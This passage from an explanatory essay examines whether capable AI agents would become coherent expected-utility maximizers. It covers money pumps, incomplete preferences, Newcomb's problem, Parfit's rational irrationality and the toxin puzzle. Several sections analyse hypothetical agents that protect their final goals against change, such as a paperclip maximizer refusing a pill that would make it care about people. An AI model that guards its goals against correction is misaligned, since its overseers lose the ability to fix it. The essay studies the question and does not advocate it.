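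That leaves money pumps, which rely on assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley thinks the pump for incomplete preferences relies on a doubtful assumption. If Jane never chooses an option she likes less than one she has already turned down, she may still swap the singing contract with the bonus for the astronaut post. But she will then refuse the contract without the bonus, because she has already turned down the better one.

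Following the rule never requires Jane to act against her preferences, as long as they are transitive and she knows what offers are coming. If every option at the end of a path were worse than the one she would give up to take that path, she would see this in advance and not take it. So whenever she gives up an option, at least one later option isn't worse than it, and the rule lets her choose that one. If she doesn't know what offers are coming, she may still do badly, but so may someone with complete preferences.

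The same rule does not help the fruit agent. After turning down an apple for a quince, it would have to refuse the pear because it prefers apples to pears, even though it prefers the pear to the quince it is holding. The rule stops the pump only by making the agent choose against one of its preferences.

This dispute affects the other axioms too. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. If no pump can force an agent to have complete preferences, those pumps don't work against agents with incomplete ones. The fruit agent can still be exploited, since it has ranked every pair of fruits it meets, but many less blatant inconsistencies may not be exploitable.

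### Whether the agent gains by filling the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell think an agent with incomplete preferences should want to complete them. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), they imagine that they have to share a pizza and value the toppings differently.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
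| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

From time to time someone offers John and David a different topping, and they swap only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of these. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet the two moves together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which they both prefer.

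They can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another, and they set the probabilities so that they get anchovy as often as before. Suppose that without the contract, 100 evenings would bring 40 mushroom pizzas, 30 anchovy and 30 pepperoni. If the contract leads to ten moves from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, they get 30 mushroom, 30 anchovy and 40 pepperoni. David gains 2 points on each move to anchovy and loses 1 on each move away from it. John loses 1 point on each move to anchovy and gains 2 on each move away, so each finishes 10 points ahead.

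Wentworth and Lorell treat any agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of this kind. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to bind or modify itself until a utility function can represent its preferences. Their argument fits Omohundro's picture better than the money pump does, because it doesn't require anyone to exploit the agent. The agent only misses an improvement it could have had, and it can discover that by itself.

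Wentworth and Lorell offered the argument as a sketch and listed its weak points. One is that John and David ignore the future when they decide on a pizza but plan for it when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell think that combination can be realistic, for instance if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand and the agent then trades short-sightedly. Another is that John and David need to agree on which offers are likely, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both.

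Petersen's article answers them. His agent plans ahead and follows a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, a formal relative of Thornley's. At each point, the agent chooses among the plans it now finds acceptable, leaving out any that an alternative had already beaten. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids both forcing and non-forcing pumps, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences don't need to be transitive, as long as they don't form a circle like the fruit agent's. When a reader suggested that the agent would still gain by committing itself in advance, Petersen replied that his results rule this out, since no other sequence of actions would predictably leave it better off by its own standards. If the randomized pizza swaps are an improvement, a planning agent can include them in its plan.

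Wentworth objected that Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen had anticipated this worry, which he calls trammelling, and answered it with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it still doesn't prefer hay, and it could equally well have set off towards the water.

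Wentworth and Petersen agree about most of what the agent would do, but disagree about whether the choices it makes after it starts acting are the ones that matter. Wentworth's description may be more useful for predicting how the agent will act once it has started. Petersen has the better case on whether the agent would repair itself, because an agent that loses nothing by leaving options unranked has no incentive, at least from losses, to rank them.

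However, an agent's earlier choices can restrict its later ones if options turn up that it had never considered. Once Jane has turned down the bonus, she must refuse the contract without it, even though she has no preference between that contract and the astronaut post. Petersen shows that such restrictions never close every gap in the agent's preferences. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent ranks all the options within each group but none across groups. If no chance events intervene, it will always be able to choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. With ten singing jobs at different salaries and ten astronaut jobs at different salaries, it can still choose freely between the best job of each kind.

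Avoiding losses in this way also takes memory, because Jane has to keep track of what she has turned down. Someone who ranked the two careers would not need to. An agent short of storage might find it convenient to complete its preferences, but it would then pay for swaps that it does not now regard as improvements, so it would have to value that convenience.

More recent work in philosophy strengthens one part of Wentworth and Lorell's case. They describe the gain from the contract as a shift in probability from worse outcomes to better ones, and the newer work gives a reason why an agent with incomplete preferences should want that shift. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds Jane's singing contract and which holds the astronaut post, and someone adds $100 to the left envelope. The left envelope offers the same chances of the two careers, plus the money. But however the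 coin lands, Jane would be comparing one career plus $100 with the other career, and she has no preference between those. Tomi Francis and Johan Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that she is still rationally required to prefer the left envelope. If they are right, even an agent with incomplete preferences makes a mistake when it ignores an improvement in its overall chances. It can choose the better gamble without ranking singing against space travel.

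### Why a capable system might remain exploitable

Bales examines the whole argument as a prediction about artificial general intelligence. He breaks it into three claims: that money pumps support all the expected utility axioms, that advanced AI will avoid being money-pumped, and that knowing an AI will behave like an expected utility maximizer is useful. He rejects all three but thinks weaker versions hold.

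The claim about the axioms fails at continuity, because nobody has produced a money pump against agents that violate it. The nearest thing involves an agent that pays a penny to escape a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same penny to escape a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. This may be odd, but each penny buys a reduction in risk, so the agent isn't guaranteed a loss. Bales thinks a capable AI might well behave like this. If it cared about suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer, it might treat infinite suffering as infinitely bad and pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler couldn't easily take £100 from such an agent by promising infinite benefit, because the agent would first ask whether the £100 could do more for that cause elsewhere. Bales is less convinced than Thornley that the money pump for completeness fails. He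 suspects it succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but he doesn't argue the point.

The argument for expecting AI to avoid exploitation is that exploitable agents are less competent, and developers, market selection and eventually AI systems themselves will do a great deal to make AI competent. Bales replies that some institutions under heavy competitive pressure are exploitable in principle. Suppose a company's three directors rank three plans as follows: Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob X to Y to Z, and Carol Y to Z to X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Its preferences form a cycle even though each director's are consistent, so it has the same problem as the fruit agent. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because the danger of exploitation is small in practice or the benefits of voting outweigh it. Part of the reason may be that boards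 seldom reopen questions they have just settled, which would stop a money pump much as Thornley's rule does.

Bales also doubts that more intelligence always brings more consistency. Many animals come closer to obeying the axioms than humans do. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which gives it more preferences that might conflict. He doesn't treat these points as decisive. Boards and animals also can't edit their own preferences, so neither comparison settles much about an agent that can.

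His main argument is a cost-benefit comparison. To pump an agent, someone must know its preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade. If one in ten of the parties it deals with meets each condition, independently of the others, then one in a thousand meets all three. If each of those takes $1, the agent loses an average of a tenth of a cent per encounter. Real agents also lose mostly to fraudsters who lie to them, better-informed investors who outwit them, and stronger parties who threaten them, and even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against these. But the estimated loss could be far too low for an AI system. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain an AI's source code, which could make its weaknesses much easier to find.

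On the other side, the effort an agent puts into consistency is unavailable for other things, such as understanding the stock market. Full consistency may also take more computation than any machine has, unless the agent describes the world so coarsely that it misses things it cares about. The fruit agent would also lose something by building a successor that pays for apples. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity plausibly outweigh its benefits. This is a judgement, since he gives no figures, but it means that anyone who expects the pressure towards consistency to make an agent fully consistent needs to argue for that.

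He accepts instead that the risk of being exploited will push AI towards approximate consistency, most of all in situations it often faces or where others have a real chance of exploiting it.

### Whether consistency predicts any behaviour

Bales's last objection is Shah's point that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else.

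Even the fruit agent passes this test, because it may want an apple at noon, a quince at one o'clock, a pear at two and an apple again at three, and be willing to pay a cent for each trade. Similarly, a tourist who buys a ticket to Rome and then a ticket home has not fallen for a money pump. So the prediction that an AI will maximize expected utility rules out no behavior until someone adds a claim about its utility function. Bales suggests basing that claim on how developers train present systems or on general reasons to expect simple goals. He admits that adding it takes away much of the argument's appeal, which was that it seemed to need so few assumptions.

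Observers can also make the opposite mistake and see irrationality where there is none. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a fully rational agent can appear boundedly rational if researchers force it to state a preference between options it cannot compare. Suppose an interviewer makes Jane choose between careers on two different days. She might pick astronaut over singing with a bonus on Monday, and singing without the bonus over astronaut on Tuesday. Since she also prefers having the bonus to not having it, someone who took both answers as preferences would conclude that her preferences are circular. But she hasn't ranked the two careers, and she chose only because the interviewer wouldn't accept "neither" as an answer. Before asking whether an agent will remove an inconsistency, one needs some reason to think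 that its preferences are inconsistent, and not just its recorded choices.

Grace accepts that consistency is compatible with any behaviour, but denies that this makes coherence arguments empty. She replies that an argument can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making any kind impossible, and that coherence concerns an agent's actual preferences as well as its outward behaviour. An observer can always make an agent's choices look consistent by inventing a preference, such as a taste for quinces at one o'clock. But if the agent has no such taste and keeps losing money that it wants, it still has whatever reason it had to change.

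Grace also infers that agents with preferences will tend to look more goal-directed as they become more coherent. Suppose an agent values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, depending on how the question comes up. It may buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and later sell it for ten. She thinks reform would probably lead it to value a red ball consistently at about twelve, and probably not to value that exact sequence of losing trades or adopt an unrelated goal. The reformed agent would want roughly what it wanted before and waste less in pursuing it, much as a company gets more done under one chief executive than under three who take turns reversing each other's policies.

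Her argument is compatible with Shah's, since his is about what consistency logically rules out and hers is about what is likely. But hers applies only to agents whose preferences are more than tendencies to behave in certain ways. Also, an agent that becomes more goal-directed need not acquire wider goals. A chess program that considers only legal moves can become far more consistent, and far better at chess, without acquiring any goals about the room its computer is in.

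Nobody in this debate has measured how strong the pressure towards coherence is. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may often be too weak to matter. If Bales is right about where this pressure acts, a capable AI might quote the same price for the same goods every day in a market where it trades constantly, and still have circular preferences among things nobody has offered it.

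## Which irrational traits an agent would reject on reflection

Some irrational traits cause an agent large losses but give it no reason to change, because the agent doesn't count the results as losses. To test whether a trait is reflectively stable, we can ask whether an agent, judging by its present beliefs and values, would give that trait to a successor it could build without using resources or making mistakes.

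In a comment on Krueger's *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, dxu described three otherwise fully rational agents, one with a false belief, one with a questionable decision rule and one with a peculiar preference. dxu argued that each of the three would tend to leave its oddity out of its successors.

### A belief that no evidence can change

The first agent is certain that 51 is prime. In fact 51 is 3 × 17, but the agent's programmers gave the statement a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. Bayes' theorem shows why. The probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

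P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

If P(H) is 1, then P(not-H) is 0, the last term disappears, and the answer is 1 for any evidence the agent had thought possible. An agent that was only 99.9% sure that 51 is prime could correct itself without needing a successor. Suppose it divides 51 by 3, gets 17, and considers this result a million times more likely if 51 is not prime. Its odds would move from 999 to 1 in favour of 51 being prime to about 1,000 to 1 against.

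The certain agent can't do this, yet dxu expects its successor to be free of the error. Nothing the agent wants depends on the successor believing that 51 is prime. Even if something did, the agent expects any competent reasoner to work out that 51 is prime, so it has no more reason to hard-code this belief than the belief that 53 is prime. It therefore builds a successor with sound arithmetic and no fixed opinion about 51, and the successor soon finds the factors.

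This depends on the agent not checking the successor's work. Suppose it tests the successor on a list of primes before handing over control, and the successor answers that 51 is 3 × 17. The agent is certain that 51 is prime, so it concludes that the successor's arithmetic is faulty. This gives it a new reason to hard-code the belief, because a capable reasoner has apparently got 51 wrong. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to examine every change closely before making it, but for this agent, such care makes the false belief more likely to survive.

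The belief may also survive if the agent builds its successor by copying. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, observes that an agent that reasons by Bayes' theorem will by default want its copies to start from its own prior (the probabilities it held before seeing any evidence), or from that prior updated on what it has learned since. An agent whose prior gives a drug a 90% chance of working would expect a successor that started at 10% to reject a drug that probably works. Similarly, an agent certain about 51 would not object to a successor with the same certainty. dxu's argument shows that the agent doesn't need to pass the belief on deliberately, but it doesn't show that the agent would deliberately leave it out.

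Most false beliefs are less protected from correction than the belief about 51. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that keeps making confident but wrong predictions about biology experiments will probably want to fix the cause, since almost any goal is easier to reach with accurate predictions. Unlike the agent certain about 51, which accepts no test of its belief, this AI accepts the experiments as a test.

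### Impatience that ends tomorrow

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists often model it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is simpler than the hyperbolic formula in the earlier example. A reward of x points is worth x if it arrives today, and if it arrives t days from now it is worth

β × δ^t × x

The factor δ discounts a reward for each day of delay, and β reduces it once if it arrives after today. If β is 0.5 and δ is 1, every reward after today counts half as much as it would today, and a reward next year counts as much as one tomorrow.

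If this agent is offered 100 points today or 150 tomorrow, it compares 100 with 0.5 × 150 = 75 and takes the 100. If both dates are a month later, it compares 0.5 × 100 = 50 with 75 and prefers to wait for the 150. But once the month has passed, the 100 points will be available immediately, and it will take them. The agent can foresee this. It now values a successor that waits at 75 points and one that doesn't at 50, so it would give up as much as 25 points today to make sure that its successor waits.

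But the agent does not want to be patient today. If someone offers it 100 points this afternoon or 150 tomorrow, it still values the first at 100 and the second at 75, so it wants its successor to take the 100. It will therefore build a successor that counts rewards on the day of the edit in full and rewards on all later days at half. From the next day on, all remaining rewards have the same weight, so the successor always waits for the larger one.

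As with the hyperbolic discounter, the edit fixes a "today" that used to move with the calendar. Shah and Krueger drew a similar distinction when they argued over whether an AI with a limited planning horizon is irrational. Shah saw nothing irrational in an agent that cares only about the next five seconds. He agreed that the agent seems less rational if the window keeps moving, so that two seconds later it cares about two seconds it had previously ignored. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, noted that an agent with a moving one-hour window would build a successor that cared forever about the first hour after its creation.

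If the edit takes some effort, present bias can stop the agent from ever removing it. Suppose the edit takes 30 points of effort and affects only the choice a month away. Making it today is worth 25 − 30 = −5. Making it tomorrow is worth 25 − 15 = 10, because tomorrow's effort counts half. So the agent plans to make the edit tomorrow, but the same calculation applies each day, and it keeps putting the edit off until the offer arrives. It then takes the 100 points. A second such offer, some time after the first, would be enough to get the agent to make the edit. It would still delay until the last day before the first offer, but on that day editing at once would be worth 50 − 30 = 20, while waiting until only the second offer remained would be worth 25 − 15 = 10.

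### Causal decision theory and Newcomb's problem

dxu's second agent follows causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. This sounds like common sense, and in most situations it is hard to fault. Philosophers disagree about how it handles Newcomb's problem.

A predictor has studied the agent and prepared two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time. The contents of both boxes are already fixed when the agent chooses.

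- Agents that take one box receive an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Agents that take both receive an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

A causal decision theorist still takes both boxes, because the choice can't affect what is already in the opaque box. If the chance that it contains the million is p, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Many philosophers accept this reasoning and say the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose badly. Others think a rule must be faulty if it reliably leaves its followers poorer.

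Now suppose the agent can rewrite itself at seven in the morning and the predictor will examine the result at noon. If the predictor finds a one-boxer, it will probably put the million in the box. Even by the agent's own narrow standard, then, the edit raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, a gain of $979,000, so the agent turns itself into a one-boxer. dxu treats this as self-modification correcting an irrational trait. dxu concedes that some people consider causal decision theory rational, but finds it at least odd that its followers would try to get rid of it.

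This seems less odd given the agent's reason for doing it. The agent has found that someone will soon pay a great deal for a disposition to take only one box, and it acquires that disposition for the money. It has not decided that taking both boxes was a mistake.

The same reasoning limits what the agent acquires. Suppose the predictor examined the agent at midnight, worked out what kind of successor it would build, and filled the boxes accordingly. Nothing the agent does at seven can change what the predictor did at midnight. So it builds a successor that takes one box if the prediction depends on an examination of the successor itself, and both boxes if the prediction depends on information from before seven. The agent expects this exception to gain it $1,000 each time it applies. *Son of CDT*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes the result as an agent for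 which the moment of its creation has a "magical significance". Any agents the successor builds also treat that moment as special. Years later, one of them could face a predictor that relied on the midnight examination, take both boxes, and almost certainly leave with $1,000.

Under a rival theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses as if it controlled everything logically correlated with its choice, including predictions that others have already made. Such an agent takes one box in both situations. Krueger reports an argument, which he credits to the researcher Jessica Taylor, that a causal agent would not arrive at UDT through repeated self-improvement: "you have to have been UDT all along". A causal agent evaluates every possible successor by its effects from now on. To want a successor that takes one box in the midnight case, it would already have to care about a correlation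 that its theory excludes.

If one-boxing is the rational policy, self-modification corrects the agent's error only where the correction has effects that count under the old rule. If two-boxing is rational, the agent had no error to correct. Either way, the agent still disagrees with its critics about predictions that others have already made.

### A preference that defeats itself

dxu's third agent wants to make paperclips but has one further preference. It assigns a utility of −10,000 to any future in which a particular string of 64 characters appears on a piece of paper. Each character is one of sixteen possibilities, so there are about 10^77 such strings, and nobody is likely to print this one by accident.

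But someone who knew about the preference could threaten to print the string unless the agent handed over some of its paperclips. Suppose such threats create a 1% chance that the string gets printed. The expected loss is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 points. If the agent builds a successor that doesn't care about the string, nobody can gain anything by threatening to print it. The chance of it being printed might then fall to one in a billion, and the expected loss to 0.00001 points. So the preference itself leads the agent to leave it out of its successor. Byrnes called this a self-defeating preference, one that is more likely to be satisfied if the agent doesn't have it.

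He expected such preferences to be unusual, and the agent might keep even this one. Deleting it helps only if outsiders can tell that it is gone, because an extortionist who thought the agent still had it might print the string anyway. A successor without the preference would also print the string itself to gain one more paperclip, so deletion makes sense only if the agent thinks such an opportunity is unlikely. The agent might do better to create a successor that still avoids the string but never gives in to threats.

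More often, an agent has a reason to keep its final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them. He calls this goal-content integrity and lists several situations in which an agent may still have reason to change its goals. It might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might want to satisfy or frustrate others' preferences about what its goals are. Or it may already have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

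Bostrom's last exception concerns storage. An agent may discard part of its utility function if processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever matter. The agent in dxu's example could do this even if nobody ever threatened it. If ignoring the string would lose it 0.00001 points and checking every sheet of paper would use up a whole point, it would do better by its own standards to stop checking.

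In all these cases, the agent changes a goal because the change serves its current goals. Whether the goal looks silly to someone else does not affect the decision.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Some ends seem so senseless that many people would call them irrational even if they never interfered with the agent's other goals. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He isn't confused about time or about who will suffer, and he knows that Tuesday is just a label on a calendar.

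Suppose that on Monday he has to book an operation for either Tuesday, when it will cause ten units of pain, or Wednesday, when it will cause one. He books Tuesday. On Tuesday morning he will want to switch to Wednesday, so if he could edit himself on Monday, he would make sure that he went through with the Tuesday operation. If he edited himself on a Tuesday, he would spare himself that day's pain and bind himself to ignore pain on every later Tuesday. Either edit would remove the conflict between his Monday and Tuesday selves but keep the indifference.

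*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) recounts the philosopher Sharon Street's defense of a person who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. She distinguishes a man whose attitude changes at midnight, and is effectively at war with himself, from a man called Indy, who is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street suggests that Indy would be calm during the pain, perhaps like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and that he no longer seems so irrational once he is described vividly.

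*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that this changes the example. If Indy feels detached from pain on Tuesdays, he doesn't suffer much then, so putting off an operation until Tuesday is ordinary. The essay's test of whether he cares about the day itself is a choice between two futures in a machine that controls his experience. In one, he suffers intensely on a Tuesday while believing it is Wednesday. In the other, he suffers moderately on a Wednesday. If he picks the second, he was never really indifferent to Tuesdays. If he picks the first, his preference looks as irrational as it did in Parfit's original case.

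This is a good test of whether someone has the preference, but judging the preference irrational still relies on intuition, as the essay says. The test also doesn't settle what the man would do about the preference. Someone who picks the intense suffering, knowing exactly what it will be like, would build a successor that picks it too.

Followers of David Hume hold that beliefs can't move an agent to act without some desire. On this view, Parfit's man could learn every fact and still have no reason to change. Others hold that some ends are themselves irrational. On their view, pain on Tuesday is as bad as pain on Wednesday, so the man has a reason to avoid it whether he cares or not, and a fully rational person would see this and respond. Some who hold this view expect a very intelligent AI to do the same. They argue that an agent that can reason generally enough to discover hard truths in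 mathematics should also discover truths about what is worth wanting.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal, contradicts that expectation. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He takes no position on whether Parfit's man is irrational, because the man could be superb at all three whether or not he is.

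Bostrom also argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any belief that would otherwise motivate it. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that are supposed to motivate it. Or it might work so differently from a human mind that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires.

The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent that gets better at prediction and planning also becomes more sensitive to what is worth wanting. Parfit's example makes it hard to see how it would. The man already knows that his preference depends on an arbitrary label, so he wouldn't learn anything new about it by knowing more. He would need to care whether his preferences are arbitrary. Those who think reason condemns his preference can answer that a rational person who truly understood this would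 begin to care. They may be right, but then the prediction depends on a disputed theory of motivation. The thesis, however, is only about what is possible, so someone could accept it and still think that the ways people actually build AI systems will rarely produce this combination of intelligence and indifference.

A different objection is that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a means that one of its goals requires, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. If this is correct, an agent could drop an odd goal without making any mistake in instrumental reasoning. But an agent deciding whether to drop a goal still has that goal, and if it chooses by expected results, it will usually expect to achieve less of what it wants by dropping it. This is enough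 to predict that it would keep the goal, even if rationality would permit it to do otherwise.

### What the agent counts as a flaw

Yudkowsky calls a property that survives in this way a reflectively consistent degree of freedom. The property can take several values, and an agent with any one of them wants to keep it. Final goals are his main example. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the killings and doesn't want them now. For the same kind of reason, an agent that wanted to maximize paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it care about people.

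He contrasts these properties with failings that a self-improving AI would probably correct on its own, such as not understanding general relativity, losing to humans at poker, or crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. Fixing any of these would help the agent achieve its existing goals. Decision theories and priors are closer to final goals. A causal agent's successor and an agent with updateless decision theory would each keep its own decision theory. A prior might lead an agent to give its money to any stranger who promised a large enough reward, because even a tiny chance of that reward could outweigh the loss. The agent would consider this a good bet and have no reason to change its prior.

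*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that an AI that can change itself will fix what it currently counts as a flaw. In their example, an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall considers its own design and correctly sees that wanting these cheesecakes leads to more of them. A person might regard both the baking and a habit of overconfident prediction as defects, but the AI has a reason to fix only the overconfidence.

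The cases support the general rule that an agent will remove a trait if it can see, by its other beliefs and values, that its successor will do better without it, and will keep whatever it relies on to make that judgement. One agent may therefore remove a trait that another would keep. Yudkowsky and Soares use curiosity as an example. Curiosity leads an agent to seek out information that may turn out to be useful, but an agent capable enough to calculate the value of a piece of information could use the calculation instead. If it values curiosity only as a means, it may well replace it, even though most people admire the trait. Most humans wouldn't, because they have come to value curiosity for its own sake.

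The rule gives clear predictions for dxu's three agents because each is almost perfectly rational, with a single flaw. dxu acknowledged that agents that are harder to describe this way, such as humans, might behave differently. An agent with conflicting drives may have no settled values by which to judge them. Byrnes thought such an agent might shift among its inclinations until one became dominant. He also expected agents that program their own successors to drift towards goals that are easy to program and debug, whether or not those goals are rational. Yudkowsky and Soares compare some human self-modification to drug addiction, in which each step makes a person less willing or able to turn back. Two agents with the same mixture of drives could end up wanting different things because they examined different drives first.

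An agent may also have values about who should judge its traits. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that bad priors and decision theories won't correct themselves, but suggested building a system that wants to defer to human judgement about them. Such a system could treat its prior as provisional and replace it with whichever one people would endorse after careful thought. Like the cheesecake baker, it would correct what it counts as a flaw, but it would rely partly on human opinion to decide what counts as a flaw.

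## When a rational agent has reason to be irrational

In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist that turns itself into a one-boxer before the predictor arrives makes money by being disposed to make a choice it considers mistaken. Similar cases arise without a predictor whenever others respond to what they think an agent is disposed to do. These cases count against Omohundro's premise that irrational behaviour has no compensating benefit.

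The economist Thomas Schelling made such cases famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a study of threats and bargaining. As Gregory Kavka sums up the point in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, someone trying to deter another person may gain from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. For example, a robber has no reason to threaten a night clerk who doesn't know the combination of the safe.

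### Schelling's answer to armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) describes a man who does know the combination. A robber threatens to start killing the man's children within five minutes unless he hands over his gold. If the man obeys, the robber may well kill the whole family to stop them from giving the police his car's number. If the man refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he means it.

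The man remembers reading Schelling and drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber that he loves his children and therefore wants them killed. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that it is agony and asks for more. The robber now has no way to get the safe open. He also has less reason to kill the man, who is in no state to write down the robber's license plate number.

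Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational on any plausible theory of rationality, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. He therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive cannot be irrational if it is rational to acquire the motive and would be irrational to lose it. The man's madness meets both conditions while the robber is in the house, but acting on it is still irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

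The drug wears off, but a lasting trait can work the same way. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer who believes that her interests consist only in her happiness. Her strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible, and it often drives her to work until she is exhausted and depressed. She considers this overwork irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her. Suppose the desire brings her 100 points of happiness a year and the overwork takes away 20. Removing the desire would then leave her 80 points worse off, so the desire is reflectively stable.

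Kate would do better still with a desire that faded whenever she got too tired, but she cannot arrange that. An AI with fine control over its own program might be able to keep the benefit without the overwork. Her case therefore gives more reason to expect lasting irrationality in people than in machines that can edit themselves.

### Whether the later acts are irrational

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Parfit's split verdict. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart and who would both do better if they harvested together. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour can foresee this and will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the favour. A farmer who judges each act by its consequences from that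 moment on can't sincerely say this, because he knows he will have no reason to keep his word.

Gauthier thinks such a farmer is mistaken about his reasons. On his view, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go best, counting the opportunities it opens up as well as the acts it recommends. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating recommends it. So the farmer should help his neighbour, even if he is about to move away.

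In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) replies with cases in which a useful disposition leads to absurd acts. Suppose the robber watches the man drink the drug and already knows what it does, so nothing the man does afterwards makes any difference to the robber. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this act is rational, since it results from a disposition that is good for the man to have.

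In another of Parfit's cases, two people are stranded on an island and neither can deceive the other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, so the other acquires a disposition to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die. He later added the condition that the agent must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit answers by supposing that the disposition once saved the person's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The added condition is then met, so Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational to keep the coconut and die.

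Gauthier could require instead that the disposition be useful at the moment of acting. But then his view would no longer cover the retiring farmer, who has no further use for trustworthiness once his own crops are harvested.

Parfit's cases make it hard to believe that an act is sensible just because it comes from a useful disposition. But he and Gauthier agree that the agent should acquire the disposition if it can, and differ only over how. Gauthier's agent can simply decide to adopt it, while Parfit's agent may need a drug, because it expects to find the act irrational when the time comes.

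### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case that almost completely separates intending from acting. A billionaire offers you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if it finds that you have it, the money will be in your account by ten the next morning. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

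Suppose you would pay $10,000 to avoid the day of illness. You would come out $990,000 ahead if you intended to drink and then did, or $1 million ahead if you intended to drink and then changed your mind. But if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. And by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, whether or not the money has arrived. Kavka concludes that you probably can't form the intention, because reasons for acting constrain intentions much as evidence constrains beliefs. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, philosophers widely agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form it just by deciding to, though some dissent.

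Gauthier, one of the dissenters, thinks that a rational person would form the intention, collect the money and drink the toxin. He points out that it would be worth spending an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a timer set to release the toxin into your mouth, if that would convince the donor. Making up your mind, he argues, achieves the same result without the bad night. Ken Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, argues that this solution fails because a rational intention does not make the intended act rational.

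In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you for intending to drink a toxin, whether or not you later drink it. Binding yourself to drink would be worth the trouble, but that doesn't make drinking rational if you are still free to pour the toxin away. An AI that could edit its own program might give itself the intention directly, but the billionaire forbids the human equivalent, which is hiring a hypnotist.

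### A deterrence game

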